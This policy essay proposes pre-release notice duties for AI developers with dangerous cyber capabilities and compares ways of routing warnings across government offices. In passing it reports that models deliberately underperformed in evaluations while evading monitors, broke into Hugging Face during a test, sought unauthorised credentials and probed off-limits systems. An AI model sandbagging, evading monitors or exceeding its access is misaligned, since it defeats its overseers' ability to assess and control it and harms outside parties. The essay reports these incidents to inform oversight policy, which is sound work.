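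A forwarding duty would have helped most with the 737 MAX, where two offices of the same agency were assessing the same aircraft. It would not have helped with Spectre and Meltdown unless somebody had first told the government. The CIA's officers were already under instructions to send names to the watchlist, so a duty without a deadline or anyone to check it may be little better than none. The desk officer's message is especially troubling because anyone at the CIA who read that the documents had been forwarded had no reason to send them again.

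Secrecy can also stop a warning from reaching the office that has to act on it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding about weaknesses in TSA's screening to 13 people across the government. TSA couldn't see the report, and the auditors were still waiting for TSA to say whether it agreed with their findings.

Missing a notice's meaning is the hardest cause to fix, because the person who misses it is usually applying a sensible test correctly. In the 2020 SolarWinds breach, attackers entered nine federal agencies through software that the agencies trusted. CyberScoop reported that the health department decided it had not suffered a "major incident", because it believed it had lost no data. That was right judged by the department's own losses, but Congress wanted to know how far a foreign power had got into the government,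 which the department's criteria didn't cover. Services Australia made much the same judgment when it rated the Medicare breach "low".

### What a list of failures cannot show

All four failures had inquiries because something had gone badly wrong, and governments don't hold inquiries into warnings that arrive on time. Anyone who studies only inquiries can learn which causes were present in the failures, but not how often the same causes were present when nothing went wrong.

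Imagine 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are secret. Ten fail to reach the right office, and nine of those ten are secret. An investigator who studies the ten will find secrecy in 90% of them and may well recommend less of it. But secret and open warnings failed at the same rate, 1 in 100:

$$\frac{9}{900} = \frac{1}{100}$$

The DNS repair mostly worked, even though it had three features that look like causes of failure in the other cases: it was secret, no law required anyone to pass the news on, and it began with one researcher, Kaminsky, approaching people he trusted. So none of these features can be enough to cause a failure by itself. They may still make failure more likely, but one success is not enough to tell by how much. Kaminsky's case is also famous because it went well, so it too comes from a selected group.

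Readers of the 9/11 Commission Report know in hindsight that Mihdhar's visa mattered, but the officers who handled it were also reading many other reports, most of which led nowhere. If they had forwarded everything, the FBI would have had to find the visa among far more material. The 2009 bomber's case shows that the right office can receive a warning and still miss it.

Manion's count of leaks is the closest these cases come to a proper base rate. It covers tens of thousands of disclosures, most of them uneventful, and concerns the objection companies raise most often. It comes from one participant's experience and doesn't measure whether the recipients did anything useful. I would still give it more weight than any of the four inquiries when judging whether telling a government office is dangerous.

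### How far the comparison with AI goes

The 737 MAX case is the closest match for a release notice. Boeing was about to sell a plane, wanted a particular decision from its regulator, and dealt with two offices that each saw part of the design. An AI developer might likewise discuss its test results with CAISI and its launch date with the White House. If the two offices don't talk to each other, neither will know that a model able to break into hospital computer systems will go on sale on 1 March.

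The comparison with 11 September is much weaker. The hijackers were hiding, and the CIA had to pick out a few facts about them from a large volume of intelligence. A developer knows its own model and chooses the release date. Few companies build frontier models, so an agency could forward every release notice it receives without overwhelming the recipients. Incident notices are more numerous. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October 2026, and some offices may soon struggle to decide which notices to read first.

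Secrecy should also matter less for a release notice than it did for Spectre or the DNS flaw. An attacker who learned the details of Kaminsky's flaw in June 2008 could have started using them, but learning that a company will release Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, on 1 March doesn't let anyone use Heron. A leak might embarrass the company, help its competitors, or attract thieves who want the model's weights. The chipmakers' case for telling very few people therefore applies to the model itself and the flaws it finds, and much less to the news of its upcoming release.

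The largest difference is in what recipients can do. Kaminsky knew whom to tell because the flaw was in software that particular people maintained, and each of them received a specific problem and a fix for it. A notice about Heron can't identify the flaws the model will find, so almost any organisation with a computer could have a reason to want the notice, but few would know what to do with it.

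## When should the duty arise, and what should the notice say?

A notice sent in the first months of training would contain little about Heron, the imaginary model that finds and exploits flaws in common software, because its developer can't yet know what Heron will be able to do. If the developer waits for test results, officials learn more but have less time to act. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, asked whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a capability or risk threshold. They thought a threshold might be harder to define, but left the choice open.

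### Five events that could start the clock

| Trigger | Who can verify it | What it misses | How a developer could delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes a threshold | An auditor or official with the computing records | Strong models trained with less compute | Leave some of the training out of the count |
| The developer suspects a capability | Only the developer at the time, perhaps an auditor later | Dangers the developer hasn't looked for | Postpone the tests, or keep the suspicion out of writing |
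| The developer confirms a capability | Outside testers with access to the model | Models just below the threshold | Ask for more tests |
| The model passes a government benchmark | The agency that runs the benchmark | Skills outside the benchmark, and models nobody submits | Submit the model late |
| A planned release date approaches | Anyone, once the model is out | Models used only inside the company | Leave the date open, or call the first customers testers |

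A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, so this trigger gives officials the earliest notice. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), expects that more efficient methods will let models trained with less compute match today's best. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants the regulator to revise the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

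A duty triggered by suspicion can penalise careful developers. If Heron's developer tests it in October and sees something worrying, it must give notice then, while a rival that never tests its model owes nothing. Kolt and colleagues warned that a legal obligation to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five conditions for any new rule, including that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories. Lawmakers could meet that condition by requiring tests at fixed points, so that developers could not avoid the duty by not testing.

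Officials would still have trouble proving when a company first suspected something, though an auditor might find the date in the company's records. The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, in areas including cybersecurity, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If they do this monitoring, their records should contain dated results.

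Confirmation is easier to check because outsiders can repeat the tests, but the developer decides when it has enough evidence. OpenAI's highest level for cyber capability, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. People can reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many", and a company may keep disputing that its model meets the threshold in order to protect a launch.

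A government benchmark takes that decision away from the company, but the developer still has to bring in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that companies left the White House briefing in August without knowing how to engage the government or how long a review would take. The model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the possibility matters to anyone who relies on a single score.

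### What 27 days of notice looked like

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of trigger matters. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It called Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began the rollout on 3 September.

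| Rule | Notice due | Days before rollout | What OpenAI could have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before release | 4 August | 30 | A planned date, but probably no conclusion about Critical capability |
| Suspected capability | 7 August | 27 | That it could not rule out Critical capability |
| Confirmed capability | 1 September | 2 | That Astra was Critical, with working exploits as evidence |

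A compute trigger would probably have come months earlier. OpenAI's posts don't mention a federal designation, so there is no public date for the benchmark trigger.

The table assumes that OpenAI would have sent each notice on the day the duty arose. If the law had allowed 72 hours, as New York's does for incidents, a notice of suspicion could have arrived as late as 10 August, 24 days before the rollout, and a notice of confirmation as late as 4 September, the day after the rollout.

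The 30-day rule looks best in the table only because the rollout date is now known. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and the timing was still unclear in early August. If OpenAI had waited until 25 August to choose 3 September, it would have had to postpone the release to 24 September to comply. The rule therefore also imposes a waiting period, although nobody has to approve the release. A notice on 4 August would also have left out the most important fact, which OpenAI established two days later.

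It would be better to combine the rules. Let $t_s$ be the day on which a developer first suspects a dangerous capability and $t_r$ the planned release date. The notice is then due on

$$\min(t_s,\ t_r - 30)$$

and the developer has to update it when either the date or the evidence changes. For Astra, that would have meant a notice on 4 August and updates on 7 August and 1 September.

Little is public about what OpenAI told officials. A White House official told Axios on 7 August that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". This suggests that the administration already knew a release was planned, but the official didn't name the office OpenAI had told or give a date. In a post that day, OpenAI promised that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test Astra. Its posts of 1 and 3 September describe its safeguards at length but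 don't mention any notice to officials. Britain's AISI did get access to Astra before the release, and tested it.

The best-documented notice is the public post of 7 August. A CISA analyst or a hospital's security manager could read it that day, whether or not anyone in Washington had passed on a message. But it gave no release date, and on 1 September, two days before the rollout, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra would be available "soon".

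### Models that never go on sale

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills called ExploitGym. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that the other, which played a key role, was an unreleased model that OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. A duty tied to release would never have applied to that model, because OpenAI never released it.

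Officials knew about GPT-5.6 and had asked in June for limits on its first customers. Those limits covered who outside OpenAI could use the model, but the danger came from inside the company. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This is the company's assessment of its own products, but if it is right, the version in the laboratory was more dangerous than the version on sale, and a release notice would have described the safer one.

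The breach is also a reason not to set a capability trigger too high. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical, so a duty that began at Critical would not have covered its release or internal testing. In a later simulation without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra, a more capable model, made no such attempts. So officials who want to know which models may break into other people's networks need to be told how a model behaves as well as how capable it is.

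Other cases also came out of internal testing. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic's agents filed their 20 incomplete visa applications during tests between May and August. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September from the previous six months, including cases where its models sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet.

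A notice about internal use probably would not have helped Hugging Face directly, since nobody knew that the agents would choose that target. But according to Fortune, OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. If an official had had a short list of companies testing models with strong hacking skills, with a phone number for each, someone could have called OpenAI within hours of the unexplained attack and asked it to check its logs.

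A natural time for a developer to send such a notice is at an alignment evaluation like the one OpenAI introduced for Astra, which a model has to pass before staff may use it. Even that would be too late for a case like Hugging Face, where the harm happened during an evaluation. A safer date is the day before the company first gives the model hacking tools and a computer to run them on. Laboratories make many experimental versions of a model, so the rule should cover only the first version to reach a given level of skill, not the hundreds that follow.

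### Reporting how much AI builds AI

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 26 October, describes a framework from ARI that would make companies disclose AI's role in developing their new models. ARI proposed it while the White House task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

ARI had described one way to do this in its August blueprint. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, with figures that an auditor could check and an account of how far humans still oversee the automated work. They would have four business days to report a material change. The regulator would publish only an annual summary that combines the companies' figures. The duties would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and have spent at least $100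 million on training in the past year. The blueprint treats a company's own use of a model as deployment, so the safety duties would apply even before a release.

Anthropic has already published a figure of this kind. In September it said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. Officials who had received quarterly filings would have seen the rise as it happened.

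The filings are also relevant to how useful a release notice would be. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, noted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the interval between new models had fallen from six to nine months to three or four. He thought it could fall to one or two months even under modest assumptions about automated research. A 30-day notice would then take up half or all of the time between models, and a quarterly filing could arrive after two new models had gone on sale, so officials would depend on the four-day updates.

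Critics can object that companies define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Some use it for any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others reserve it for AI that works on its successor without people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Two companies with the same practices could therefore file very different numbers. A regulator could fix this by writing the definition itself. OpenAI made a similar request in September, when it called for common international measures of progress towards self-improvement but ruled out licensing or compulsory checks before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

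It's also unclear what officials should do with the number. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that for years people have used each generation of models to help write the next. A share of 26% may mean that research is speeding up, or only that Claude has taken over the duller parts. Fist and colleagues think the evidence points to rapid progress towards automated research but is less clear on how dangerous that would be. They still want the government to see more, because much of the best information stays inside the companies and a filing would be a small burden if the danger never comes.

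Ball raised a broader objection to rules for automated research. He acknowledged that the public mostly relies on faith in the laboratories, but he doubted that policymakers could design sound safety standards for them. This is a stronger objection to ARI's binding standards than to its filings, because a company can report its practices even if no one yet knows what standards it should meet.

The phrase "material change" is harder to defend. If every five percentage points counted as material, a company that grew like Anthropic would have filed five extra reports in about half a year. But a company could decide that no single step in a steady rise was material if the rule left "material" undefined.

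### What to put in the notice

Suppose Heron's developer writes to the government on 2 January, 30 days before banks and utilities get access. A useful notice could fit on two pages.

| Item | What Heron's developer writes |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | We suspect that Heron can write working attacks on common server software without help. We expect to confirm or withdraw this by 20 January. |
| Test evidence | Heron exploited 14 of 20 recently published flaws, with its safeguards off. We ran the tests ourselves. |
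| Safeguards | Heron refuses 90% of prohibited requests in our tests. We know of one way around this and haven't fixed it. |
| Planned recipients | 300 of our staff already use Heron. Twelve banks and utilities come next, then the public. We won't publish the weights. |
| Dates | Staff since 15 December, banks and utilities from 1 February, public from 1 March. |
| Contact | A named engineer and a deputy, with a telephone number that one of them answers at any hour. |
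| Later changes | We will report a new date, recipient, test result or bypass within two days. |

The conditions of a test matter as much as the score, as OpenAI's results for Astra show. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. The published results came from the version with advanced cyber access, not the one ordinary customers get. An official who saw only the 100% score would not know how far to trust it or which customers it applied to.

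Figures for safeguards need the same care. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one in twelve requests still got through, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will care more about those failures than about the refusals.

The list of recipients should separate those who get the full model from those who get a restricted one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's strongest cyber features at first. Officials who knew only the public release date might have thought everyone would get these features on 3 September. The company giving notice also has to keep the list up to date, as Anthropic's incomplete list of Glasswing partners showed in the spring.

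The notice shouldn't contain details of any unfixed flaws that the model has found. During its tests, Astra found and used two such flaws in V8, and on 1 September OpenAI was still disclosing them to V8's maintainers. Officials need to know only that the developer has sent the details to the maintainers. Leaving the details out of the notice also limits the damage if it leaks.

Kolt and colleagues proposed a much longer document. Governments would receive information about training data, hardware, data centre locations and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, reports of incidents and near-misses, and descriptions of safeguards. The proposal covers more than Heron's notice in almost every respect, but its main list of contents includes neither a release date nor a contact person. Kolt and colleagues designed it to help governments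 understand the technology and write better rules. A hospital's defenders would have had little use for most of it, and they would have needed the release date.

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of the proposal. California, New York and Illinois require public reports on new models and confidential reports of serious incidents, and companies that follow the EU's Code send the AI Office a detailed model report. Reporting of near-misses is still voluntary in the United States. President Biden's order had required the early reports on training that Kolt and colleagues cited. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* correctly warned that the next administration might overturn the order's reporting rules, and found no clear channel for reports that the order didn't cover.

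Other parts of the proposal have had less success. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to receive safety information only if they contributed their own, and suggested that each company pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. The three state laws and the EU's incident rules don't include either measure. Their idea of protecting reporting companies from legal liability has had a little more success, and Australia is considering a version of it.

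### False alarms, secrets and small developers

A duty that starts at suspicion will produce some notices about models that turn out to be harmless. Astra's did not, but one case says nothing about how often that will happen. Suppose a share $q$ of suspicions proves right. Let $B$ be the benefit of hearing early about a dangerous model and $C$ the cost of a false alarm. The early notice is worthwhile on average if

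$$qB > (1-q)C$$

If one suspicion in five proves right, reporting suspicions is worthwhile only if the benefit of hearing early is more than four times the harm of a false alarm. For Astra, the benefit was 25 extra days.

How much harm a false alarm does depends mostly on what officials do next. If they read the notice, ask some questions and mark it "suspected", it takes up a few days of work. If they respond as the Commerce Department did to Amazon's warning about Fable, a false alarm can take a product away from every customer for weeks. A company that expects that response will be slow to suspect anything. So a low threshold for giving notice makes sense only if the threshold for acting on it is higher. ARI's blueprint comes close to this. Officials could halt a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would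 need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues answered that developers could share commercially sensitive details only with governments, and even only with certain agencies. Telling only some agencies is risky, because one left out may be the one that needs the warning. But a warning needs to reveal few secrets. Heron's notice doesn't mention its architecture, training data or methods. It does give the release date, which is valuable to a competitor only until 1 March.

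If a law lets companies redact, some will redact too much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, raised this concern about the RISE Act, a Senate bill that offers developers protection from lawsuits in return for disclosure. His group tentatively endorsed the bill, but according to VentureBeat, he thought the 30 days it allows between a release and the required disclosure could be too long in a crisis, and noted that a company could keep its secrets by accepting liability. For a notice as short as Heron's, lawmakers could rule out redacting the capabilities, the dates and the contact.

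Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that some developers may lack the staff to collect and report so much information. The usual solution is to exempt them. ARI's $100 million threshold would leave out most small companies. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill, would limit its disclosure duties to the largest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill also exempts fully open-source models.

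That exemption is reasonable for the long public documents that the bill requires, since open-source developers already publish much of what would go in them. Copying it into a rule about release notices would be a mistake, because a warning is most useful before a developer publishes weights that nobody can recall.

A small team might improve someone else's open-weight model until it could do what Heron does, while staying far below every threshold for compute or spending. A capability trigger would cover that team, but the team may have no one who can run the tests. Kolt and colleagues suggested that governments with enough resources could help developers make their disclosures. A team of five could send the weights and a planned release date to a testing institute, whose staff could fill in the notice's lines about capabilities and evidence. Some open-source developers would refuse on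 principle to show a government their work before publishing it, but they could still send the date and a telephone number.

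## How can one notice reach every office that needs it?

The developer has to send Heron's two-page notice to a particular office, but most of the people who could use it, such as hospital security teams, work elsewhere. A government can get the notice to more offices in four ways. It can require the first recipient to forward the notice, build a portal that delivers it to several bodies at once, appoint a coordinator to sort notices and call in other agencies, or set up a standing board of operational and policy offices. Each draws on an existing law, government practice or detailed proposal, but only the coordinator was designed with AI models in mind.

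### Forwarding within 24 hours

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to forward it to CISA as soon as possible and within 24 hours. CISA then has 24 hours to make the report available to the agencies responsible for each sector and to other appropriate agencies.

Suppose the law is fully in force when Heron breaks into the Ohio hospital in April 2027. The developer knows the people at CAISI from earlier tests, so it tells only them, at 9 a.m. on Monday. CAISI doesn't defend hospitals, but it must tell CISA by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and CISA must tell the health department by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. It probably doesn't matter that Heron acted without instructions, because the definition of a reportable incident that National Law Review quotes covers anything that jeopardises a system "without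 lawful authority" and doesn't require a human attacker.

The forwarding duty is not yet in force, more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law. It begins only when CISA's final rule on company reports takes effect, according to the statutory text on PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal law. CISA sent that rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

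Much of the delay comes from a dispute over companies' reporting duties. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and industry groups objected to its breadth and cost. Federal agencies could have started forwarding the reports they already receive before that dispute was settled if Congress had given their forwarding duty its own start date. Anyone who writes a similar duty for AI notices can avoid the problem by giving it a separate start date.

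CIRCIA also wouldn't help with a release notice, because no incident has occurred. If Heron's developer told the NSA in January that the model was coming, CIRCIA would not require the NSA to tell CISA. The law doesn't bind state officials either, so California's emergency office could still decide whether to forward what it received.

### One portal for several bodies

The EU opened its portal on 11 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's email reached Services Australia. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, built and runs the portal. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting in products sold in the EU (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

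A manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a flaw or incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to choose between speed and accuracy. OpenAI spent 29 days checking its facts before it wrote to Australia, but under these rules it could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

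The manufacturer addresses its report to one national incident response team, usually in the country where it makes most of its product-security decisions. Through the portal, that team and ENISA see the report at the same moment, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The team then forwards it to its counterparts in every other member state where the product is available. If a company based in Dublin reports a flaw, the team in Lisbon hears about it only when the Irish team passes it on. The law requires the team to forward the report "without delay", which is a weaker requirement than CIRCIA's 24 hours.

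Some of the portal's rules would work poorly for urgent warnings. If a manufacturer picks the wrong national team, the report may become invalid and have to be resubmitted. That is an odd penalty, because the portal already connects all the teams and could redirect the report. If the portal is down, manufacturers should wait for it to come back, although they may contact their national team directly in the meantime. I would make that contact compulsory, because attackers can keep exploiting a flaw during the outage.

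The portal couldn't accept Heron's release notice, and it might not accept a report of Heron's break-in either. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and that term may not cover an AI agent acting without instructions. For now the portal accepts only compulsory reports, but ENISA plans to add voluntary ones, including reports of near misses, in a later phase.

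### A coordinator who calls in other agencies

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a system for reporting what AI models can do, ideally before the models are released. The idea comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. The paper quotes a guide to that practice, in which the finder keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. In the proposed system, a coordinator would answer that question for the finder.

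They illustrate the process with a model that learns to attack critical infrastructure:

1. The developer tests the model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws by itself. In other cases the "finder" could be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator, a government office that accepts reports from all finders through a standard form.
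3. The coordinator identifies the report as a cyber matter and sends it to CISA, which leads the working group for cyber threats.
4. CISA repeats the tests, finds the results alarming and tells the National Security Council in the White House. The developer meanwhile tightens security around the model.
5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several sectors, so that operators can patch them.

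A year later, an adversary of the United States builds a similar model and achieves little with it, because defenders have already fixed the most serious flaws. A year now looks optimistic, given AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models.

The working groups are the part of the design most useful for routing reports. The coordinator can send a report to a whole group at once, through a mailing list or something more secure, and each agency knows in advance which others it will work with. If no agency is responsible for a danger, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers, the coordinator keeps the case until it finds someone better suited to handle it. Services Australia had nobody in the coordinator's role, and its staff treated OpenAI's email as a report of an ordinary software flaw.

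O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 a report, which is cheap if one report prevents a serious attack, but CAISI's entire budget is about $10 million.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested four possible homes for the office: Commerce's export-control bureau, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), CISA, and an office in the Energy Department. The export-control bureau already had experience receiving such reports in 2024. But Commerce took Fable offline in June 2026, so developers might think carefully about what they write to the bureau. O'Brien and colleagues thought companies would worry less about reporting to the AI Safety Institute because its parent, NIST, is not a regulator.

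The drawback is that the coordinator passes on only the reports it considers noteworthy, so if its staff misread Heron's notice, nobody else may get a chance to correct them. The proposal warns against the opposite problem, in which companies report everything to avoid blame and bury the important cases. A coordinator could handle both problems by sending every agency a one-line entry for each report, and the full text only to the agencies it matters to.

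### A board with both channels on it

When a US government agency discovers a software flaw that nobody else knows about, a standing board decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for spying. The procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017.

Under the charter, the agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat has one business day to notify a contact at every member agency. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' experts have seven more business days to look for a compromise. If they find none, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.

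The members include agencies that want to use flaws, such as the NSA and the CIA, and agencies with reasons to fix them, such as the Treasury, Commerce and Energy Departments. The White House budget office and the State Department also take part. Operational and policy offices therefore hear about a flaw on the same day, and the agency that would prefer to exploit it can't keep the others from finding out. The same conflict would arise over Heron, since a model that finds flaws in hospital software is also valuable to an intelligence agency.

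The process has gaps that a board for AI notices would need to close. The health department has no permanent seat. The charter lets other agencies join when a flaw concerns them, but they would have to know about the flaw to ask. An agency with a strong interest in the outcome runs the secretariat. Under the charter, agreements with private companies may also restrict what the government can disclose. If NSA staff found new flaws while testing Heron, the nondisclosure terms that the June order allows might keep those flaws out of the process.

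Little has been published about how well the board works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 10 first considered in earlier years. The office did not say how many the government kept secret. The 10 older cases suggest that the board revisits its decisions, which an agency acting alone might not do.

A board is better suited to making decisions than to issuing warnings. If OpenAI's email had been handled on this timetable, every member would have known by Friday 11 September, but they would have had until Friday 18 September just to state their positions. Services Australia shouldn't leave a vulnerable portal online for a week while departments discuss it. A board works better for a release, because officials may have a month to decide whether to ask the developer for limits and which hospitals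 should get the model early.

### What faster routing would have changed in Australia

OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach reached the government 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later, on day 92. The table shows how several rules would have changed those figures. The last two rows assume that the law also required OpenAI to report the breach within 72 hours of documenting it. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, day 54.

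| Rule | Days before OpenAI's email | Days inside government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 83 | 9 | 92 |
| The recipient forwards within 24 hours | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| A portal tells every office at once | 83 | Almost none | About 83 |
| OpenAI reports within 72 hours, with no routing rule | 57 | 9 | 66 |
| OpenAI reports within 72 hours through a portal | 57 | Almost none | About 57 |

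A forwarding duty would have cut the total by about 9%, and the portal would have cut it by about 10%. A 72-hour deadline for OpenAI would have cut it by 28%, so if Australia could pass only one of these rules for incidents, it should choose the deadline. The deadline would still have left the first 54 days, most of which passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

The forwarding figure also assumes that the 24 hours start when the email arrives. Services Australia's security team took 35½ hours to pick up the email, by which time the deadline would have passed. If the 24 hours started when staff read the email, the team would have had until 59½ hours after it arrived, but agencies could then gain time by checking their inboxes less often.

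The duty would also have to name the right offices. Under CIRCIA, reports go to a cyber agency first. A similar Australian law would have brought in ASD on the first day instead of the sixth, but the report might not have reached the AI Safety Institute or any minister. To reduce the nine days to one, the law would have to list the prime minister's office or require ASD to notify that office within the same 24 hours.

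With earlier notice, ASD could have helped Services Australia confirm the flaw on Friday, and the portal might have gone offline before the weekend. Telling the prime minister eight days sooner would have done less for security, but it would have given his government more time to look for similar break-ins at other departments before it faced the public.

### Why routing matters more before a release

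An incident notice often comes after a long search for the facts, so a few days inside government add little to the total. With a release notice there is no such search. The developer knows that the model exists and chooses when to release it. If it gives officials $N$ days' notice and the news takes $D$ days to reach a particular office, that office has

$$N - D$$

days to prepare. The table applies the one-day and nine-day delays to Heron and to GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI announced a suspected danger 27 days before the rollout and confirmed it two days before.

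| Notice | Days left after a 1-day delay | Days left after a 9-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, 30 days before release | 29 | 21 |
| Astra, suspected capability | 26 | 18 |
| Astra, confirmed capability | 1 | −7 |

The nine days were about a tenth of the Medicare delay, but they would use up almost a third of Heron's 30 days. With only two days' notice, an office at the end of the Australian chain would hear a week after the public did. OpenAI announced both of its conclusions publicly, so officials could read them without waiting for a colleague, whereas a confidential notice would reach those offices only if other officials passed it on.

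Because the developer sets the release date, it also has a remedy that doesn't exist for incidents. If Heron's developer hears nothing from CISA by 10 February, it can telephone, send the notice again or postpone the release. I think it would be fairer for lawmakers to start the 30 days when the developer submits the notice correctly, and leave the government to deal with its own slow offices. If the 30 days started only when every listed office had confirmed receipt, an office that disliked the model could delay it for months by not answering.

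Good routing still can't give offices more time before a release. If a developer sends the notice on the morning of the release, the notice period $N$ is zero, and even the best portal can only spread the news quickly once the model is out.

### The details that decide whether it works

All four designs rely on someone reading the notice, so each needs a named official with a deputy. The rule should also specify who takes over if that official's post is abolished. The charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, and the White House abolished that post six months later.

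Companies need backup contacts too. On the EU's portal, each manufacturer has one primary representative and up to 20 others, and any of them can continue a report that a colleague has submitted. But they can't see one another's unsent drafts, so if an engineer saves an early warning and goes home ill, her colleagues may think she sent it.

Someone needs to watch the **address** at all hours. Services Australia could have sent every message from an AI developer to its round-the-clock operations centre at little cost. It would also have helped to know at once that OpenAI's email was genuine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known developers and evaluators an electronic signature that would mark their reports as high priority. The EU is more relaxed and lets a new representative file up to 20 reports while the national team is still checking that they work for the manufacturer. That is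 sensible for a warning, because a false report only wastes an afternoon and a delay could leave a flaw open.

An **acknowledgement** lets the sender know that the notice got through. It should come from a person, since an automatic reply shows only that the mail server works. If OpenAI had expected a human answer within four hours, it would have known by 6.42 a.m. on Thursday that it should call. Forwarded notices also need a human acknowledgement, and only the recipient should be able to mark them as received. This would prevent a mistake like the CIA officer's message that the FBI had the hijacker's visa documents.

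The **severity rule** should count novelty as well as damage. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. Staff consider features such as a flaw's technical effect, whether attackers could automate its use and how it could affect the public, then choose from a short list of actions that includes "Track", "Attend" and "Act". The Medicare breach would probably have ranked near the bottom on those features, and Services Australia did rate its impact "low".

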